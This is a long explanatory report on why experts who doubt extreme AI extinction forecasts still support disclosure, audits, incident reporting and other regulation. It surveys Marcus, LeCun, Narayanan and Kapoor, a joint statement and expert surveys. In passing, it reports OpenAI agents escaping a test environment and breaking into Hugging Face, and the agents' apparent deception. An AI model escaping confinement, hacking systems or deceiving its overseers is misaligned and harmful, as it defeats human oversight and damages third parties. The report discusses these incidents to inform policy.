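# Why experts who doubt extreme AI risk forecasts still call for government regulation and international coordination

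## The dispute over AI risk forecasts and who takes part in it

Experts on artificial intelligence disagree about whether it could one day kill most people or end human control over the future. Some see a large chance of this happening soon, while others dismiss it as science fiction. Yet many of those who dismiss it ask governments for some of the same measures as their more worried colleagues, such as published safety tests, mandatory accident reporting and cooperation between states.

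Existential risk is the chance that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses control over its future. Catastrophic risk covers any very large harm, such as mass deaths or the collapse of vital systems, whether or not humanity survives. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Many who fear it expect it to come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research faster. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system's behaviour and aims match what people intend.

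In this report, an extreme forecast is a prediction that AI has a substantial chance of killing most people or permanently disempowering humanity, often within years or a few decades. "Believers" are people who find such forecasts credible enough to act on, and "doubters" are people who think they are wrong, far too high or baseless. Neither label implies a judgment about who is right.

### The Coxon resignation

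On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the AI industry. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the long first stage of building a model. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure it operates under, but not fake. He wrote that researchers see the hazards and carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He added that private companies should not be deciding alone whether to build this class of technology.

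In his most widely shared claim, Coxon wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe" their technology might wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, confirmed this within a day. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," he wrote, adding that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Constantin (2026) reported in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that others joined in. Samuel Marks, also of Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more worried. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, wrote that recent progress had led him to see a meaningful risk. Coxon told the news site Axios that he had left two months before his shares would have vested, which weakens the suspicion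 that he was promoting his employer's product.

The most relevant reply came on 10 September from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, defended Coxon against personal attacks and accepted his testimony about what people inside the companies think, but denied that their belief in an outcome makes it likely. He argued that training a model gives nobody expertise in how wars work or how societies respond to attack. In his view, nobody needed to worry about extinction by 2030.

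Marcus and Hubinger contradict each other less than the headlines suggested. Hubinger put the chance of extinction by 2036 at a little over 10%, which leaves a nearly 90% chance of survival. Marcus was answering the claim about 2030, so both could be right about their own dates. They mainly disagree, and sharply, about whether anyone has given a good reason to expect extinction by any date.

In the same week, Donald Trump said he had no concerns about extinction, while US lawmakers and the European Union joined laboratory staff in calling for limits (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*).

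### Five ways to doubt

Doubters have different arguments. Marcus presumes that superintelligence will come eventually, while others think the word makes little sense. A person can hold one of the five positions below and reject the rest, and the dangers that a position does not rule out differ from one to the next.

**AI will not become capable enough soon.** Yann LeCun is the best-known holder of this view. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, was chief AI scientist at Meta and now runs AMI Labs. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He gave his technical reasons in a keynote at the UN's Open Source Week in 2026, which Belshaw (2026) transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI*. LeCun argued that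 large language models mostly store knowledge and retrieve it at the right moment. He said they can invent "a little bit" in coding and mathematics because a computer can automatically check whether a program runs or a proof holds. Other fields have no such check, so he argued that self-improvement hardly applies to them. He expected human-level intelligence to take much longer than two or three years. He added in Seoul that October, as 박 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, that AI advances gradually across many fields, so no all-powerful system can appear suddenly.

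As of late 2026, "a little bit" is out of date for mathematics, since AI systems have proved conjectures that specialists had failed to prove for decades. LeCun's exception for code and mathematics is also a large one, because AI research consists largely of writing code and measuring whether a score went up. Recursive self-improvement, if it comes, would start in the areas he exempts. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, thinks self-improvement has already started. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November 2026 reports unanimous agreement among its authors that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. The update gives a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Its main evidence is an estimate that AI was already speeding up research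 at one company.

That forecast is about ability. It doesn't show that people will die, so a reader could accept every figure and still agree with the doubters below. LeCun's point about robots and the physical world also holds up better than his point about invention. But for anyone who is calm in 2026 only because they think the machines are not clever enough, that reason has been getting weaker.

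In 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that human institutions will slow AI's effects. They call AI a "normal technology", a term they also apply to transformative technologies such as electricity and the internet. They distinguish three processes that run at different speeds: researchers invent methods, companies turn methods into products, and people and organisations rebuild their work around the products. The last step takes decades. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, until they redesigned the factory floor around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use came to between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. Where mistakes can kill, as in medicine, regulators and cautious buyers slow adoption further.

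People who accept extreme risk forecasts also tend to assume that a sufficiently capable AI system will acquire power, so everything depends on aligning it first. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but they dispute that power will follow. They define power as the ability to change one's surroundings, and argue that people can withhold it from AI systems through limited permissions, monitoring, automatic shut-offs and audits. They also argue that "superintelligence" is not a useful concept, because the fair comparison for an advanced AI is a group of people who have AI tools of their own.

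By November 2026 the emphasis had shifted. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They still argue that the speed of human and organisational change determines how quickly AI affects society. They add that institutions provide stability but need serious reform, and that resilience, society's ability to absorb and recover from harm whatever its source, is the most neglected defence.

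The title refers to a chart that plots how seriously a person takes AI's potential against how seriously they take the bottlenecks between a capability and its effects. Many AI executives score high on potential and low on bottlenecks because they expect superintelligence to remove the obstacles. The three researchers observe that some of the industry's fiercest critics score the same way, and therefore put their effort into slowing the technology down. People who score low on potential and high on bottlenecks treat existing professions and rules as fixed and want AI to fit around them. The missing quadrant is for people who score high on both. The researchers give the example of drug development, where AI may find candidate drugs faster but clinical trials still take years. The useful question there is whether anyone can make trials faster without making them unsafe.

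Kapoor and colleagues now also take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to measure it. In their first tests, they asked AI agents to do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. They describe a growing gap between tasks a computer can check and tasks that need judgment. This distinction, which they reached by experiment, is close to LeCun's. They plan to repeat the tests as models improve, which is wise because such results can become outdated within months.

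The bottleneck argument has two weaknesses. First, Narayanan and Kapoor left military AI out of their 2025 analysis because they said it has its own dynamics, and armed forces in a crisis may adopt AI faster than hospitals do. Second, slow adoption protects people only from systems that can't do harm until someone adopts them. The OpenAI agents that hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026 did so without any customer having to reorganize its work around them. One break-in is very far from extinction, but slow adoption, the safeguard this view relies on most, did not prevent it. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably answer that resilience is meant to deal with such incidents.

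**Marcus argues that nobody has shown how capable AI would lead to human extinction.** He does not believe that present systems or those coming soon want to take over. Even if machines did want to, were superintelligent, and could not be unplugged, he thinks someone would still have to explain how this would lead to the death of every human being. He has never seen anyone who believes in this outcome address that question with any sophistication. He considers *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the bestseller by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the best attempt so far. He praises it as a call to take AI risk seriously but finds its account of the actual extinction weak.

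Blake Richards, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Guillaume Lajoie and Dhanya Sridhar had approached the same gap from biology in *The Illusion of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay for the magazine *Noema*. One species drives another extinct by outcompeting it for resources, hunting it or altering its environment, and they argued that AI at the time could do none of these. They added that AI depended on people to mine its materials, build its chips and supply its power, so a system intelligent enough to destroy humanity should also recognise that doing so would destroy its own supply chain. AI still depends on people in these ways in late 2026, but it is unclear how long that would last in a world of capable robots, and someone who believes in the risk would say that a system could wait until it no longer needed people.

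Yudkowsky's standard answer to the demand for a specific path to extinction is that a beginner playing a grandmaster cannot say which moves will lose the game, yet can be sure of losing. The comparison has some force against anyone who treats a missing story as proof of safety, but less as evidence for a particular probability. Chess has fixed rules and a board that both players can see, and it ends when one king is checkmated. Killing eight billion people spread over a planet, some of them on remote islands, takes logistics as well as intelligence, and the two sides disagree about how far superior intelligence would get an attacker. Marcus's objection also applies much more to extinction than to lesser disasters, because a path to a blackout or an epidemic with mass deaths is far easier to describe.

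Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, that the probabilities assigned to human extinction by AI mean little. Insurers can estimate the probability of a house fire because houses burn every year, and astronomers can estimate the probability of an asteroid strike because the physics is well understood. Human extinction by AI has no record of past cases and no accepted theory to calculate from, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgment. Nobody can check that judgment for rare events, since a good record on elections or product launches is little evidence of skill at forecasting a one-off catastrophe.

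Hubinger presented his figure of "more than 10%" as his own opinion, and no published calculation supports it. Someone with the same evidence might say 1% or 40%, and neither could point to anything that would settle the disagreement. But doubters who reject the figure for this reason cannot also claim that the danger is negligible, because the evidence does not support a confident estimate of zero either.

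**Some critics argue that the forecasts distract from harm that is already happening.** The most prominent are the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. In March 2023, they wrote one of the best-known statements of this view with Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, in reply to an open letter that asked for a pause in training large models. They said companies were already exploiting workers, taking data without permission, flooding the public with synthetic media and concentrating power in a few hands. They also argued that talk of godlike machines shifts responsibility from the people who build and deploy a system to the system itself.

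More versions of the argument appeared in September 2026. In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, Biddle (2026) complained that the technology world was too busy imagining doomsdays to attend to a real one that had arisen between nuclear powers. Marcus thinks a decade of warnings has made the leading companies richer, because investors take "this could kill us all" as a sign of how powerful the product must be. In *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, Constantin (2026) reported that Ng, a computer scientist who has taught machine learning to a very large audience, also called the warnings a publicity wave meant to shape regulation. Ng had told a US Senate forum the same in 2023.

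None of this bears on whether the forecasts are true, since a warning can serve a company's interests and still be correct. The complaint is about where attention, money and political effort go, and it assumes that concern about one danger takes away from concern about another. That may be true for a legislator who can pass only one bill this year, but it is less obvious for a rule that would address both dangers.

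### Doubters who reject new regulation

It would be easy to conclude that doubters secretly agree with everybody else about policy. Several prominent ones do not, and they have reasons.

LeCun has opposed regulating AI research for years. "Regulating research and development in AI is incredibly counterproductive," he told the *Financial Times* in October 2023, as reported in PYMNTS's *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn*. He accused the leading companies of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that only incumbents can meet, and likened the effort to regulating aviation before modern aeroplanes existed. Three years on, he worries most about access to information. In the keynote that Belshaw transcribed, he argued that people increasingly learn about the world through AI assistants, and that if a handful of American and Chinese companies own them all, those companies' biases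 will filter what everyone else reads. His remedy is open models, which any country or group can adapt, and he regards bans on them as a threat to democracy. *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (Kitson, 2026) reports that when the United States blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos 5 models in June 2026, he compared the move to banning the printing press.

The argument that rules are premature has weakened more than the argument about concentrated power, because there is now AI to regulate. According to 박's report, LeCun told his audience in Seoul that, with suitable safety standards, developing AI is safer than building a jet. Jets are among the most heavily regulated machines. He may have in mind standards that engineers adopt voluntarily, but the comparison does not obviously support leaving developers alone.

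Ng instead distinguishes the underlying technology from its applications. In *keep open source free*, a letter written while France and Germany were resisting the EU's plans for general-purpose models, he argued that a medical device that uses a model to interact with patients is an application, and a government can regulate it as one. The model itself is a general tool, and he feared that burdens on those who build it would stifle open-source development. His objection is to rules that burden model developers, which leaves plenty of room for other kinds of regulation.

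Michael Lind, a political writer, applies similar reasoning to the whole field. In *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, Lind (2026) writes that "There is no 'one' AI" and argues that there should therefore be no one AI law. He considers the existing laws on medicine, commerce, communications and national security adequate, with modifications. In support, he cites Trump, who promised to look for wrongdoing with the "already existing Criminal and Civil Justice System", and Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under Joe Biden and pointed out that AI is not exempt from the law. Khan supports his position only in part, because the words he quotes also call for pursuing "any new efforts alongside enforcing existing laws". Lind doesn't trust the industry to police itself either. He objects that most of the successful examples given by defenders of self-regulation come from industries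 such as video games, where failure does the public little harm, though this objection holds only if AI could do a good deal more harm than a video game.

Emil Michael, the US Defense Department's chief technology officer, dismissed Coxon's post as part of a "doom loop" of fears about jobs, data centres and change in general. According to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026), he thought that the free market, cooperation across the industry and engagement with government could mitigate the harms. He did not explicitly oppose new legislation, but he did not say it was needed. His department also has an interest in the matter, having broken with Anthropic over the safeguards the company wanted on military use. Michael insisted that the armed forces must be able to use software "for all lawful purposes, in an unconstrained way".

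Whether someone doubts that AI will cause extinction therefore predicts very little about which laws they want. LeCun and Gebru both think the extreme forecasts are wrong. LeCun warns against regulating research, while Gebru and her co-authors asked in 2023 for regulation to make companies disclose their training data and the design of their models. Marcus calls the end-of-the-world scenarios absurd but also writes of many real risks. In 2025, forecasters who disagree about superintelligence published a joint text on the views they shared.

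People who believe extreme AI risk forecasts have an obvious reason to support regulation, because almost any government would want to inspect a technology that has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone. Experts who doubt the forecasts but support the same inspections need a different reason.

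## What experts on both sides recommend, in surveys and joint statements

In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University, held a two-day workshop where people with opposing views of AI looked for firm disagreements about the next few years. Participants included Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote "AI as Normal Technology". To their surprise, the participants found no such disagreements. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher who also attended, then drafted a joint statement from his conversations with both camps. Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of *AI 2027* and Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of "AI as Normal Technology" reworked it until they agreed that it represented their views. The magazine *Asterisk* published it on its blog that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027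 & AI as Normal Technology*.

### The eleven points

The two camps still disagreed about where AI is heading. The *AI 2027* side thought superintelligence could transform the world within a decade, and Narayanan and Kapoor did not. Much of the joint text turns on "strong AGI", which the six define as AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, but faster and cheaper. Their first five points are forecasts:

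1. Until strong AGI exists, AI will be a normal technology.
2. Strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it were developed and deployed in the near future.
3. AI will soon match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability.
4. AI may still regularly fail at everyday tasks such as booking a flight, and strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029.
5. AI will matter at least as much as the internet.

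The other six are about policy, though two of them are partly judgments about the technology:

6. Alignment is unsolved, so nobody should rely on it as the last or only defence.
7. Current AI systems must not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decision-making.
8. Frontier developers should have to disclose their safety measures. Independent auditors should examine models during and after training, and whistleblowers and outside researchers need legal protection.
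9. Governments need enough technical expertise to follow the industry and evaluate its models.
10. The spread of AI through the economy is generally good.
11. Rapid self-improvement in secret would be dangerous, and governments should watch for it.

The policy points are more specific than those in the usual joint declaration, and the six recorded their differences beneath them. Narayanan and Kapoor think alignment helps but expect other controls to help manage AI's effects too. The other three agree about weaker systems but expect those controls to fail as AI becomes superhuman, so they consider alignment indispensable. On the seventh point, the *AI 2027* side might one day hand important decisions to AI systems that had passed rigorous tests of alignment or control. The eleventh point is the most surprising agreement, because Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that self-improvement would lead to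 superintelligence. They signed because secrecy would hinder oversight whether or not it did, and they had already conceded that successful self-improvement would make their thesis more likely to be wrong.

Some of the forecasts looked wrong within a year. Under the fourth point, the six predicted that in early 2029 AI systems would still "not be able to independently discover new science". The mathematical proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 already count against this. Objecting that mathematics is not strictly science, or that people still chose the problems, would be a weak defence of a prediction with more than two years left to run. Under the first point, they wrote that AI "won't be capable of operating autonomously for long periods" before strong AGI. But in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, working together over an extended period without anyone directing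 them.

The agreement on dates has also weakened. In 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen gave strong AGI an even chance of existing by 2030, 2035 and 2033 respectively, so they only barely endorsed "probably not before 2029". A year later their organisation forecast a 35–65% chance before 2028, and anyone near the top of that range can no longer endorse the fourth point. The third point has held up well, since AI has largely solved many of the benchmarks that were hard in 2025. It is still unclear whether AI will manage the flight to Paris, their example of an errand it might still bungle at the end of 2029.

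Most of the policy points still hold, because they don't depend on AI progress being slow. A duty to disclose safety tests makes sense whether or not AI can prove theorems, and the case for the sixth and seventh points looks stronger after an incident in which agents got out of a test environment. Shorter timelines make the ninth point more urgent, because a government that takes five years to build expertise would be too late if the faster forecasts are right. The tenth point does depend on the forecasts. Part of the argument for spreading AI widely is that people learn its strengths and weaknesses as they use it, and that protects them less if strong AGI is two years away than if it is twenty.

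### What larger groups of experts have said

Six people who chose to write an essay together are weak evidence of what a whole profession thinks. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports answers from a larger group of 111 people with graduate training, published research or professional experience in machine learning. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, and about one in ten replied. Most of those he approached had written papers for NeurIPS, the leading AI conference. He added about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of his LinkedIn contacts and a group of safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that supported his work.

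Respondents rated nine statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Most (77%) agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", and 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are "generally overstated". Those figures add up to 120%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 20% of them agreed with both statements. That is nearly half of those who called the risks overstated. A person can consistently think that a danger gets too much public attention and still want the people who build the technology to take it seriously.

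Field also found that opinions clustered around two views. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that people could always switch it off, while others expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own. Yet only 17% of the sample agreed that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. Respondents from industry disagreed more strongly than safety researchers did, although both groups were tiny.

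Field suggests that some doubt comes from unfamiliarity with the safety literature. People who knew the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue similar subgoals such as self-preservation, were less likely to call the risks overstated. But the correlation was only −0.23, which means that familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that answer. Worry could also lead to familiarity, since worried people have more reason to read about safety. And when Field gave respondents a short text to read, including a passage on alignment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, their opinions barely changed. Better explanations may not persuade many doubters, so any agreement on policy probably has to be one they can accept without changing their minds about the risks.

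None of Field's statements mentions a law, however, so a researcher could agree that colleagues should worry about catastrophic risks and still oppose government regulation. One respondent complained that the United States was copying Europe's "incredibly stupid behavior" by restricting AI development. Field came closest to the subject when he asked when humanity should build AI that surpasses the best human scientists, with answers from "never" to "as fast as possible". Most safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon", and the other groups were divided.

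Intelligibberish's 2026 headline, *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse*, seemed to contradict Field's findings completely. The article summarised a University College London survey that Elizabeth Gibney had covered in *Nature* that April, in a feature on whether warnings of AI doom are realistic. The survey team had collected thousands of answers in researchers' own words and sorted them by hand. In RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team member who did most of the sorting said the researchers' worries were far more varied and immediate than talk of extinction suggests, and acknowledged that personal judgment had shaped the categories.

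In another well-known survey, the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences and journals to estimate the probability of outcomes as bad as human extinction. The result fell between the earlier figures. According to Field, roughly 40% put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%.

The share of AI researchers who take catastrophe seriously is 3%, 40% or 77%, depending on the question. The samples differ too, but the questions differ more. People answer an open question with whatever comes to mind first, which for most is something they have already seen happen. When asked for a probability, everybody gives a number, including those who had never thought about the matter. It is easy to agree that researchers "should be concerned", since doing so commits nobody to anything. The same person could write about misinformation in the first survey,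 enter 12% in the second and tick "agree" in the third without changing their mind.

For a report published in April 2025, the Pew Research Center asked American AI experts and the wider public a question closer to policy. It asked whether they were more concerned that the US government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough, and majorities of both groups chose "not far enough". This is the most direct evidence that support for regulation reaches well beyond people who expect extinction, because no survey of AI researchers has found that a majority expect it. But the question is relative, so someone who wants a single privacy law and expects Congress to pass nothing gives the same answer as someone who wants to halt all frontier training.

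Joint letters have a similar problem. In July 2026 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised one with more than 200 other signatories, including more than a dozen Nobel laureates. SiliconANGLE's *Prominent economists, tech executives call for new regulatory approach to AI* (2026) reports that they asked policymakers to build the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer AI towards benefiting humanity, a goal almost no one would oppose. The letter does show that concern about jobs and the economy now brings in people with no stake in the argument about extinction. Even Daron Acemoglu, an economist known for doubting that AI will do much for productivity, told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI's Economic Reckoning*, that AI would probably displace 10% of jobs within a decade.

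### What individual doubters ask for

Gary Marcus has made the most detailed demands of any prominent doubter, many of them long before the alarm of 2026. In written answers to US senators, Marcus (2023) asked for licences and watermarks for all deployed generative AI systems, so that people could trace harm to its source. He wanted companies to reveal much more about how their systems work and what data they use for training. He also called for a new liability framework and for independent scientists with the power to evaluate the systems. He had already told the Senate that the country needed an AI agency, and he still thinks so.

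In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance. Marcus (2026) opposed the bill in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. He considered a permanent, unilateral ban too broad and certain to leave the United States behind. He also thought its sponsors underestimated how hard it is to measure such abilities and neglected present harms. But he was open to a temporary pause, perhaps for several years, until regulation and alignment had improved. He recommended wording by Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the 2023 letter that asked for a pause. Under Aguirre's proposal, developers could build more capable and autonomous systems only after showing an independent authority, "with high assurance", that they could control them.

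Someone who doubts the forecasts can still favor strict regulation. A man who calls extinction scenarios absurd recommended a rule that was written by one of the best-known campaigners against extinction risk and is much stricter than anything in the joint text.

Two weeks later, Marcus (2026) responded in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy* to the investors Joe Lonsdale and David Sacks, who had argued that liability for harm made regulation unnecessary. He replied that aviation has both and needs both. Senator Josh Hawley had asked him in 2023 why Congress should not simply let people sue. Marcus had answered that lawsuits can take a decade or more and that existing law leaves gaps, for example where someone produces billions of pieces of misinformation. Karen Kornbluh, a former director of the US National AI Office, added that cars, planes, drugs and financial services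 all have government standards, verification and incident reporting as well as liability.

By early October, Gary Marcus was predicting that AI would cost lives. Moriarty (2026) reports in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* that Marcus considered both self-regulation and the White House's safety frameworks insufficient.

In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) drew similar conclusions from the Hugging Face break-in. They called the September debate about extinction a "distracting media frenzy", but they wanted legal measures for development and testing as well as for products. They argued that a law that applies only to products would have missed the models in the summer's incidents, which had not been released to the public. In their account, OpenAI's researchers used inadequate controls and failed to monitor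 agents that had ample time and computing power to look for a way out. They wrote that better confinement might have stopped the agents, but that no test environment is perfect and a sufficiently powerful model might escape from the best one available. This is close to what many believers say. Narayanan, Kapoor and their counterparts had already accepted a less urgent version of it in 2025, when they asked for audits during training rather than just before release.

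At Stanford, three professors discussed the same incident on 22 September. According to Stanford HAI's *Can AI Be Slowed Down?*, their proposals included independent testing, greater transparency, public oversight, safer system design and much more money for research on how AI behaves. The physicist Surya Ganguli stressed that groups of interacting models may behave in ways that single models do not, and that the science of such groups is only beginning. The political scientist Rob Reich worried most about the agents' apparent deception and the lack of a mature science to explain it, and saw "genuine cause for concern". The panellists are not clearly doubters or believers, and their proposals and concerns do not depend on an estimate of the probability of extinction.

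A doubter's reasons can quickly go out of date while the recommendation survives. *Are AI existential risks real*, published in July 2025 by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, advised policymakers to spend most of their effort on more urgent harms, arguing in part that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents could soon do AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician. That prediction has held up poorly, as AI now does a growing share of the research at leading companies. But the commentary also called alignment an unsolved problem, supported continued research on it and held that protective measures would become necessary as general intelligence approached. By that reasoning, those measures are needed now, sooner than the commentary expected.

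In the autumn of 2026, Tom Wheeler, a Brookings scholar and former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, argued for public rules in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (Wheeler, 2026). He wanted AI companies to make decisions in the public interest. Donald Trump then reached an agreement with the companies. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026), Wheeler objected that they could still define the scope and scale of their own oversight, a concern that applies whatever the chance of extinction.

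The table below compares these demands. A dash means only that the statements described above do not take up the measure.

| Measure | Joint text in Asterisk | Marcus | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure by developers | Yes, of safety measures | Yes, especially of training data | Stanford panel; Gebru and her co-authors |
| Independent testing or audits | Yes, during and after training | Yes | Stanford panel |
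| Incident reporting | Yes, with quick publication | Quotes Kornbluh's call for it with approval | Kornbluh |
| Protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers | Yes | – | – |
| Government expertise or oversight | Yes | Yes, through an AI agency | Stanford panel; Wheeler |
| Alignment research | Yes | – | Brookings (2025) |
| Legal control of development before release | Audits only | Yes, for the most capable systems | MacCarthy and Beier |
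| Liability for harm | – | Yes | Kornbluh |
| Licences for deployed systems | – | Yes, in 2023 | – |

The recommendations overlap most in the first two rows, where Marcus, the Stanford panel and both sides of the joint text all want outsiders to be able to see and check what developers do. Support is less consistent for measures that would let an authority stop a developer.

### Who is missing, and what "regulation" means to them

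Nine out of ten people didn't answer Field's email, and he acknowledges that those interested in AI safety may have been more likely to answer. The safety researchers he recruited made up only about 9% of the sample, and even if all of them agreed that researchers should be concerned, agreement among everyone else would still be about 75%. The main problem is that nobody knows what the NeurIPS authors who didn't reply would have said, and doubters who find the subject tiresome are likely to delete such an email.

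Funding may also have influenced the results. Some researchers quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* said the AI Impacts results leaned towards alarm, and AI Impacts has received money from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common. An AI safety fellowship funded Field's study. Both results suited their sponsors' outlook, though that alone does not make the answers false. The University College London team had its own view of "extinction narratives" and sorted free-text answers by judgment, so its figure deserves the same caution.

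The joint text raises a different problem, because its signatories chose themselves. In its favour, the people at the workshop were looking for disagreement, so they did not simply find the agreement they had come for. But Narayanan and Kapoor are unusual doubters, since they expect AI to saturate the benchmarks and, in the long run, perhaps to automate most cognitive work. Many researchers are more sceptical about the technology itself. In a survey of 475 researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, published in March 2025, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up existing methods would produce general intelligence. Such researchers might see less need for audits during training, or might by now have changed their minds about the technology, and the joint text does not show which.

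Rishi Bommasani, who later wrote *The missing quadrant* with Narayanan and Kapoor, argued in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) that AI research has no established way to form a consensus on policy, and that papers by small coalitions are no substitute for one. His model is the UN's climate panel, for which governments and organisations nominate experts and a bureau selects authors to balance disciplines and regions. The authors meet repeatedly and try to reach agreement by argument rather than by voting. When they cannot agree, they use fixed terms for degrees of uncertainty, and the reports include their dissenting comments. The six who wrote the joint text recorded their differences, but nobody nominated them and no outside body reviewed the result.

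Several prominent doubters would probably have refused to sign the joint text. Yann LeCun objects to regulating research and development, and Andrew Ng objects to burdens on those who build general models. Milton Mueller, a Georgia Tech professor who has studied information technology policy for four decades, rejects the idea of a single all-powerful AI. Neuroscience News' *The AI Apocalypse Is Not a Real Existential Threat* summarises his view that AI is a collection of specific applications governed by existing laws, from copyright to medical regulation. He wants rules that target particular systems, according to TUN's *Georgia Tech Scholar*. He could honestly say in a survey that he supports regulating AI, but he might still oppose a law that regulates frontier developers as such, which the eighth point of the joint text asks for.

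The same ambiguity affects people who agree on the danger. The *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026), which the Federation of American Scientists produced with the Future of Life Institute, sorts people into camps by how they expect AI to develop. Those who expect superintelligence might think that autonomous cyberattacks beyond human control require a "revolutionary regulatory approach". Someone who expects slower progress could fear cyberattacks just as much but want better-funded security agencies, and both would tell a pollster that regulation does not go far enough.

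There is less evidence that experts agree on international cooperation than on any of the domestic measures. Pew asked only about the US government, and Field did not ask about governments at all. The joint text mentions coordination but contains no proposal for a treaty, an international inspectorate or a shared standard. Among the individual demands, the closest to a call for cooperation is Marcus's complaint that the Sanders-Casar ban was unilateral, which implies that he would judge a ban differently if it also bound other countries.

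## Why a small probability of catastrophe can be enough to justify a rule

Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is very unlikely can still want a rule to reduce the risk, just as people insure their houses against fire without expecting one. If the loss would be enormous, even a small cut in its probability is worth some money. This reasoning explains part of the agreement on disclosure and testing, and why that agreement weakens as measures become more expensive.

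### How the calculation works

The calculation uses five quantities:

- p is the probability of a catastrophe over some period if there is no rule.
- r is the share of that probability that the rule removes.
- L is the loss if the catastrophe happens, in dollars.
- B is the value of the rule's other benefits, such as a reduction in harm that AI already causes.
- C is the cost of the rule, including any useful products it delays.

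Multiplying p by L gives the expected loss. A 1% chance of losing $1,000, for example, is an expected loss of $10. A rule that removes a share r of the probability saves the same share of the expected loss, so it is worth having if

p × r × L + B > C

The probability of catastrophe and the cost of the rule must cover the same period, so a ten-year risk should be compared with ten years of compliance costs. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that two estimates of that probability may differ only because they assume different circumstances or safeguards. It adds that multiplying likelihood by severity does not show how large either is.

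As an illustration, suppose the catastrophe would kill all 340 million people in the United States, and each life is valued at $13 million. L is then about $4.4 quadrillion. Economists infer the value of a life from what people pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,300 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $13 million to prevent one expected death. Suppose also that B is zero, and that one person puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% while another puts it at 10%.

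| Policy | Worth at p = 0.1% | Worth at p = 10% | Cost | Lowest p that justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting rule that removes 1% of the risk | $44 billion | $4.4 trillion | $1 billion | About 1 in 44,000 |
| Pause that removes 10% of the risk | $440 billion | $44 trillion | $1 trillion | About 1 in 440 |

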